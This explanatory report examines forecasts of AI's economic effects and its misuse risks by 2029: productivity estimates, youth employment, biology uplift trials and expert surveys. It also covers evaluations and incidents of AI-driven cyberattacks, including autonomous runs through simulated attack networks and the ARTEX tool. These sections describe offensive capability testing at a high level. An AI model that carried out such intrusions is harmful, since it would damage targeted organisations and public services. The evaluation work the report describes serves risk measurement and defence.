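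Most offices can use AI without new wiring or buildings, and people have adopted it quickly. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people who used AI used it rarely. Generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

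### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the argument from slow diffusion. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may have no good sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without formal approval. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The AI Futures Project says people can adopt AI this way because using it is much like asking an assistant, so they don't have to redesign their existing work.

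Those surveys count anyone who uses AI, however rarely, so people could still be using it for only a small share of their working hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but the company transformed shopping. A government official who asks a chatbot one question about trade policy could affect millions of people.

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than across the economy. AI companies are already skilled users of their own products and face little regulation. If they built AI far more capable than people, the project expects that this AI could help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy. It accepts that factories would be harder to change, because they would need robots and new equipment.

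Much of this dispute is about how much real-world experience future AI will need. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developing self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If future AI learned as efficiently as a teenager, this need for experience would slow it much less. Nobody has shown that AI will become this efficient by 2029. The history of electricity can't settle the question either, because electricity could not help people redesign their factories, as AI might.

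The company in He and colleagues' study offers a small test of both views. With unlimited spending and pressure from its leaders, it took ten months to double one measure of output. That is very fast compared with 40 years, but slow compared with progress in AI, since Anthropic released three major models in the same period. Even with these advantages, people had to reorganise how they reviewed one another's work, and the company was better placed to do so than most.

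### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the most influential pessimistic estimates of AI's economic effects in 2024. He estimated its effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The central idea is a multiplication:

gain in TFP = share of the economy made up of affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

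Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 5% of the economy and cuts their cost by 14%. The gain is 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007, or 0.7%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, the figure Karger and colleagues report for Acemoglu. The 5% and 14% are illustrative, and any other pair with the same product would give the same result.

The result is small because Acemoglu judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were worth little, or that AI could not yet do them reliably. Both judgements concern AI at about the level of 2024, so his estimate is a forecast for the narrow reading of the question. If AI could reliably do a quarter of all work at 30% lower cost, the same multiplication would give 7.5%. People who cite his estimate as a forecast of what all AI will do by 2029 are assuming, usually without saying so, that later models won't widen the range of tasks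 much.

The figure may be low even for 2024. The study behind the estimate of working hours put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The top of that range comes from the same kind of multiplication, 3.5% of hours × a 25% time saving, and already exceeds the 0.7% that Acemoglu's rate would produce in a decade. The comparison is loose, because labour productivity and TFP are different measures and workers may not use all the time they save to produce more.

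Other economists have estimated much larger effects. Karger and colleagues cite estimates by Aghion and Bunel, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, and by the OECD, whose figures are for the countries most exposed to AI.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, TFP | 0.07 | 0.35% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 | 1.3% to 3.0% |
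| Aghion and Bunel, TFP | 0.5 to 1.3 | 2.5% to 6.7% |
| OECD, labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 | 2.0% to 6.7% |

Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate is almost 20 times Acemoglu's. They started from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software, rather than assuming superhuman AI. Their range depends on how many of those tasks firms could profitably automate and how quickly they would do it. Such different estimates for roughly the same technology are another sign that economists disagree about AI's effects even when they agree about its abilities.

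These estimates don't cover a world in which AI does most research. Savings on existing tasks raise output once, but faster research could keep raising it. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical models in which this feedback produces explosive growth. They also cite a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of such growth by 2100 if AI could replace human labour broadly. Erdil and Besiroglu listed regulation and physical limits among the things that could prevent it. The weak-link argument is a strong reason to doubt explosive growth within the five-year window, because a few slow steps are enough to hold back everything that depends on them.

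### Young workers and the job market

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among people at the start of their careers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put this group's employment 19% below that of its peers.

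Danish data make it harder to attribute the decline to AI. According to Karger and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers directly, the decline should have been larger at firms that used it. Changes in demand or in how firms organise work could have caused the decline instead. However, comparing firms by whether they adopted AI would miss some of its effects. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year, or because it has lost business to a competitor that already uses it.

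The wage evidence is also inconclusive. When employers want fewer workers, wages usually fall along with employment, but in the Stanford study, wages in the exposed jobs rose. Davis found in 2026 that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the American economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

One possible explanation is that firms now employ fewer beginners and rely more on experienced staff. If a team has five juniors who earn $60,000 each and five seniors who earn $120,000 each, the average salary is $90,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $97,500 without anyone getting a raise.

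The wider job market seems to have changed little so far. Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable. Young workers could still face a serious problem. If the affected group held 1% of all jobs, a 19% fall in its employment would reduce total employment by only 0.19%, less than ordinary changes in the economy can produce. But the Stanford result doesn't establish that mass unemployment has begun, since the Danish evidence leaves open whether AI caused the decline at all.

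### What could economic data reveal by 2029?

Economists will probably not be able to detect AI's effects in national growth figures by 2029 unless those effects are very large. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, for reasons unrelated to AI. The difference between two five-year averages then has a standard error of √(2/5), or 0.63 points. A change would have to be about twice that, or roughly 1.3 points, to stand out clearly. Only the highest estimates in the table above reach this level. To detect Acemoglu's 0.07 points in the same way, economists would have to compare two periods of more than 1,600 years each.

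The effect of rapid AI progress could also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. The median forecasts of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey imply that it would add only 0.8 percentage points to annual growth up to 2029. If those economists are right, AI could surpass people at most mental work by 2030 without a clear change in the growth figures by then.

Only the most dramatic forecasts are easy to test. Unemployment of 10% to 20%, which Amodei thought possible, would be obvious, although people might still dispute whether AI or a recession had caused it. Unemployment near 5% in 2029 would be good evidence against his forecast, but it would reveal almost nothing about smaller effects.

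Comparisons between firms are more promising, because the firms face the same recessions, interest rates and laws. Researchers could track hiring, output and wages at firms that adopt AI early and at similar firms that adopt it late, as He and colleagues did with individual developers. They would have to measure finished products and sales as well as activity, because researchers who counted only lines of code would have concluded that programmers had become 17 times as productive.

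Stable economic data would be even less informative about catastrophic misuse. National statistics reflect what millions of workers do, but a small group could cause mass harm even if AI had not spread widely. The weak-link argument applies to attackers too, because AI that plans an attack quickly is of little use to people who cannot obtain the materials or carry out the plan. But those obstacles differ from the ones that slow firms, so researchers have to study them directly.

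## Can a few people use AI to cause mass harm before it is widely adopted?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their argument about slow adoption to deliberate harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

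An attack using AI does not require wide adoption, which widens the range of possible outcomes by 2029. If five people used AI to start an epidemic, millions could die in a year when the growth figures looked normal. The essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many new domains. These beliefs are consistent, because slow adoption by firms does not slow a small group that already has access to a capable model.

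Biology is the most studied example. An infectious disease can spread far beyond the people who release it, so a small group could in principle do enormous damage.

### Attempts, success and damage

The expected harm from attacks in a year is a product of three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success.

AI could increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would otherwise have thought it hopeless to try. It could raise the chance of success by explaining procedures and correcting mistakes, and it could increase the damage by helping to identify a more dangerous pathogen. Because these factors multiply, twice as many attempts with three times the chance of success would mean six times the expected harm.

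In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) worked through a detailed version of this calculation. He considered only attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. He imagined future AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps attackers plan. His estimates assume no new safeguards.

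| Righetti's estimates | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people in the model who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total number of people able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

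The number of people able to do it rises 11-fold, but the annual risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. He left the damage from each epidemic unchanged in this scenario. He estimated that expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped people discover dangerous viruses.

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them nobody would die. A risk of 0.15% a year means one such epidemic about every 670 years on average, and a risk of 1% means one a century. Righetti is very unsure of both figures. His 90% range for the annual risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without such AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave similar medians, 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it, but they had seen his analysis first, so their agreement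 is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

Researchers can test part of the second factor by measuring how much AI improves people's laboratory work, but no experiment can show how many people would attempt an attack.

### What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial randomly divides people into two groups, gives only one of them AI, and sets both the same task. Both groups need internet access, because an attacker would have it too. Suppose 2% of people succeed with no help, 30% with the internet, and 33% with the internet and AI. AI then raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 30% to 33%. Comparing the AI group with people who had no help would make AI seem to increase that chance more than 16 times, because it would credit AI with what the internet already provides.

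Two early studies tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much of what the students learned was due to AI. A later RAND study with 45 participants included such a group and found that people with AI did not produce significantly better plans. Both studies tested only planning, so they don't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

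### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest trial of laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus, without using a dangerous one. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

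The researchers gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals should not have hidden much of what the models could do. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group managed this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

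After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group could easily have come out ahead, since it needed only two more successes. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

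The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had enabled 27% of novices to finish, as a median forecast predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. If the true rate had been 10%, the chance would have been about one in ten. A rough calculation from the same counts puts the upper limit on AI's effect at about 7 percentage points, less than the 10 points in Righetti's scenario. The comparison is loose, however, because his scenario concerns graduates making influenza.

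The trial also differed from a real attack. It was easier in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of completing one continuous project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and be better at using AI.

Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The virologists made the largest errors.

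| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After the results, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate covers outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, including those caused by accidental laboratory leaks. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of AI users succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did, the forecasters raised their estimate to 0.7%. Their estimate rose by a smaller factor than the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles.

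### Expert scores on written and computer tests

AI does far better in tests that don't involve physical work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed experts. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA in a real laboratory.

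AI also helps novices a great deal when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the AI.

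One explanation for the gap between these results and the trial's is that physical skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may also miss bad advice or not know what follow-up questions to ask. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

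A third explanation is that the advice itself was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to decide which of the supplied pieces to combine and how, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Only 29 people used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the physical stage could have been as high as 41%, which would make the physical work less of an obstacle than the 21% suggests.

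If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The real number would probably be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect future trials could find greater uplift. But no known laboratory trial has used 2026 models, and better advice might leave more people stuck at the next step. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

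### The 2025 survey of biosecurity experts

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters about how particular AI capabilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. If those annual rates held for five years, the cumulative chances would be about 1.5% and 7.3%.

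Most of the respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt the fivefold rise in risk that the survey, read alone, seems to imply. o3 was also among the models available to the trial's participants, and AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The experts had treated a high score on the written test as a sign that AI could help people in the laboratory, but for novices in 2025 it was a poor sign. The later and somewhat different survey, in which the median fell to 0.2%, is better informed on this point.

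The experts' estimates were also not very consistent. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, which is less than the 1.5% they gave for a high test score, even though the first development would be far more dangerous. Perhaps some respondents took a high score in early 2026 as a sign of rapid progress by 2028. Otherwise, the order makes little sense, so the estimates are useful mainly as a rough guide to the size of the risk.

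### Why developers classify models as dangerous

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run an eight-week trial with a new model, and they do this by setting capability thresholds. At OpenAI, a model rated "High" for biology could substantially help novices create known threats, and one rated "Critical" could help experts develop new ones. Anthropic uses similar levels. In a 2025 statement that Righetti quotes, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". It then applied the "High" rating.

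The companies that added safeguards in 2025 had said only that they could not rule out such help, which is a much weaker claim than that they had shown it. A company that sees a one-in-five chance that its model would help an attacker may sensibly add safeguards, even though it thinks the model probably would not help. These ratings are therefore compatible with the trial's result, which came out later, in February 2026, and did not rule out moderate uplift.

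The developers' own tests suggest that AI helps both experts and novices. Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety test report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise with 33 highly trained biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the assessors judged no plan fully workable. The exercise included no laboratory work.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers outside the United States had used its models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. The company closed their accounts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not prove that anyone intended harm. In India, police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others had asked chatbots about a poison, but Digi24's *Inteligența artificială,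 folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* says it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

### Materials, equipment and skill

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI may make information easier to get but that attackers would still need materials, specialised equipment and know-how. Australian experts quoted by Lianhe Zaobao make the same point and estimate that the equipment and materials would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

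"Tacit knowledge" is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the term covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this kind of judgement is a real barrier, but warn against relying on inexperience alone for protection.

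The 2025 trial supports part of their argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relied on tacit knowledge. Yet very few people in either group completed all three core tasks. Beginners seem able to learn basic skills, but combining them is much harder.

AI could weaken the remaining barrier by supplying some of the expert judgement, as its scores on written problem-solving tests suggest, or by controlling laboratory robots, which would reduce the need for manual work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly operate specialised biological design software by themselves. More people could then use that software, and experts could test many more designs. According to Digi24, Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told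 the Guardian that for people who already have laboratories, AI amplifies existing expertise instead of replacing it.

The known laboratory trials have tested only novices, which therefore leaves an important gap in the evidence. Skilled people need less help to become dangerous, and a trial that finds no benefit for novices is little evidence about whether AI would help skilled people. In Righetti's model, laboratory biologists with PhDs are a tiny fraction of the population but contribute more than half of the risk before AI improves, because he judges them both more capable and more likely to try.

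AI is less able to remove the need for materials, which governments can make harder to get. The experts in the 2025 survey expected the risk to fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules would help against attackers wherever they get their advice, including from models whose weights are public. Cyberattacks need no such materials, so governments can't prevent them this way.

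## Will AI make cyberattacks catastrophic or only more frequent?

Hardly anyone has attempted a biological attack, so researchers rely on laboratory trials and expert estimates. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen every day, so researchers constantly get new evidence about them. But most of it concerns fraud and theft, and a rise in fraud is weak evidence about whether somebody will shut down a power grid.

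### What loss figures can show

Americans' reported losses from cyber-enabled crime doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how these losses would grow. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
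| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Between 2022 and 2025, losses grew by about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert expected slower growth than this even if AI progress is rapid, but the experts also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in that scenario. Losses of $70 billion in 2031 would not prove that AI had made crime worse, because losses would have been higher if the earlier trend had continued.

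Many respondents expected deception to cause the increase, through faked voices and videos, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. Seven million frauds costing $10,000 each would total $70 billion without any large event.

The risk of a disaster can also rise while total losses hardly change. Suppose a country suffers a million attacks a year at an average cost of $20,000, or $20 billion in total, with a 1% chance that one of them becomes a major harm event. If AI doubles the number of attacks of every kind, losses rise to $40 billion and the chance of a disaster rises to about 2%. If AI instead enables ten more groups a year to attack the power grid, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance rises to about 10%, but losses stay near $20 billion in most years. Researchers have to test what AI can do against protected networks to notice this second kind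 of change in advance.

### How fast AI is improving at hacking

The most detailed public tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2025 they completed half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, as METR does for software. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

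In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate would make the horizon 8 times as long, and the faster rate about 34 times. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

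Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

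### From single tasks to whole attacks

A real attack on a company usually requires dozens of connected steps. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to complete an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

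| Model | Simulated network | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
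| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished all of them. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a modest improvement, but finished all 32 three times in ten.

Small gains in reliability on each step can suddenly make whole attacks possible. If all 32 steps are equally hard and the model gets one try at each, it needs a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 30% of its runs (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). Raising the per-step rate to 98.4% doubles the share of finished runs to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry, but the calculation helps explain why forecasters who see steady progress on separate tasks may still be surprised by the first complete attack.

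The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. The difference between three and six successes out of ten could easily be luck, although the later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would complete all 12 runs in a set of 12 about one time in 15. But luck cannot plausibly explain the whole difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models.

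### What the Zero Energy result means

Zero Energy is a more realistic test than its predecessors because its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it also has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The models were told to obtain a particular administrator's password data and were given no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

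The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI's test network took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time it was used. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, an attacker's budget would not be much of an obstacle.

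The models had several advantages that an attacker would normally lack. They ran without the safeguards that block hacking requests in public versions. A setup error also let them reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

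The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. The earlier ranges did not penalise actions that would have triggered an alert. If defenders had a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape them about 1% of the time. The chance of escape would be about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours (0.9^15.4) and about 57% at its fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that faster models could be much more dangerous to a defended company even if they were no better at finding weaknesses.

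AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' ability in this network, since better software around the model, more computation or human guidance might improve the results. But the success rate against real companies could be lower, because their staff may catch an attack early.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but notes that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. The result is therefore most worrying for organisations with weak protection and no one monitoring for attacks.

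### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under its framework, a "High" model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, while a "Critical" model can, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards.

OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" has stronger outside support than the biological ratings of 2025, which companies applied because they could not rule out a danger. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the models' behaviour in Zero Energy, a simulated network, supports the rating. A result from one simulated network can't show how many real systems the models could break into.

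### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The AI did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic for most of this account.

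A year later, attackers with much less skill could automate their work. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free tool that uses ordinary language models to carry out many stages of an attack. Criminals and other hackers have used it since at least August 2026. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use it to attack several targets at once, and that some attacks have gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies still circulate.

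In one campaign, attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers used it to gain access to more than 2,250 customers' systems through a cloud backup service. The tool produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which may alert defenders, but its speed leaves them little time to react.

WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, Britain's welfare department and the European Commission. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October, shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada took its export-permit system offline and restored it on 28 November,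 three days after discovering the breach. These attacks disrupted public services, but the damage reported to date is far below that of a major harm event.

The timing of an incident is poor evidence that AI caused it. On 13 November, the day the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX, American flights stopped for hours, and problems at large banks followed within days. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that some of the disruptions had ordinary technical causes, others remained unexplained, and no evidence linked them to the tool. Treating every unexplained failure as an AI attack would exaggerate the trend, but a count limited to proven cases would miss some attacks.

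### Attacks on essential services

Some of the most physically destructive cyberattacks of 2026 may have needed no AI. In October, hackers raised the temperature in commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites in France, and at least 15 fires broke out. French officials blamed an Iranian military unit. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* quotes an estimate of tens of millions of euros in damage, which is at most about a thousandth of the financial threshold for a major harm event. Experts thought the attack was easy, because several of the devices were obsolete or ran outdated software.

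The attackers also reached several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* adds that attacks in August took a British power plant offline for several days and hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. These cases weaken the argument that essential services are safe because attacking them takes rare skill, but they are also evidence that attackers can disrupt such services without causing a catastrophe.

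The harm from a cyberattack can depend more on how quickly people notice and recover than on how sophisticated the attack is. In November, a further attack raised the temperature of refrigerators holding French blood supplies. Staff noticed quickly and moved some of the blood, so there were no serious consequences. If nobody had noticed, or if the attackers had disabled many hospitals on the same day, patients could have died, and 50 deaths would have been enough to count as a major harm event.

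To meet the $100 billion test instead, an attack would probably have to spread through a supplier or software that many organisations share. The attack on the backup service shows that one supplier can expose thousands of customers, but 2,250 customers would have to lose an average of $44 million each to reach $100 billion. The average loss could be smaller if an attack spread through a larger supplier or through software that most companies use. A global catastrophe is much harder to imagine. Power, water or food supplies would probably have to fail across many countries for a long time, and none of the attacks of 2026 came close to causing that.

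### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders have coped with a similar change before. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that people cannot match. "Fuzzers", for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it fail. Criminals could freely get these tools too, but they came to be used mainly for defense, because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems they tested. A company can search its own code before release, while an attacker often has to probe the finished product from outside.

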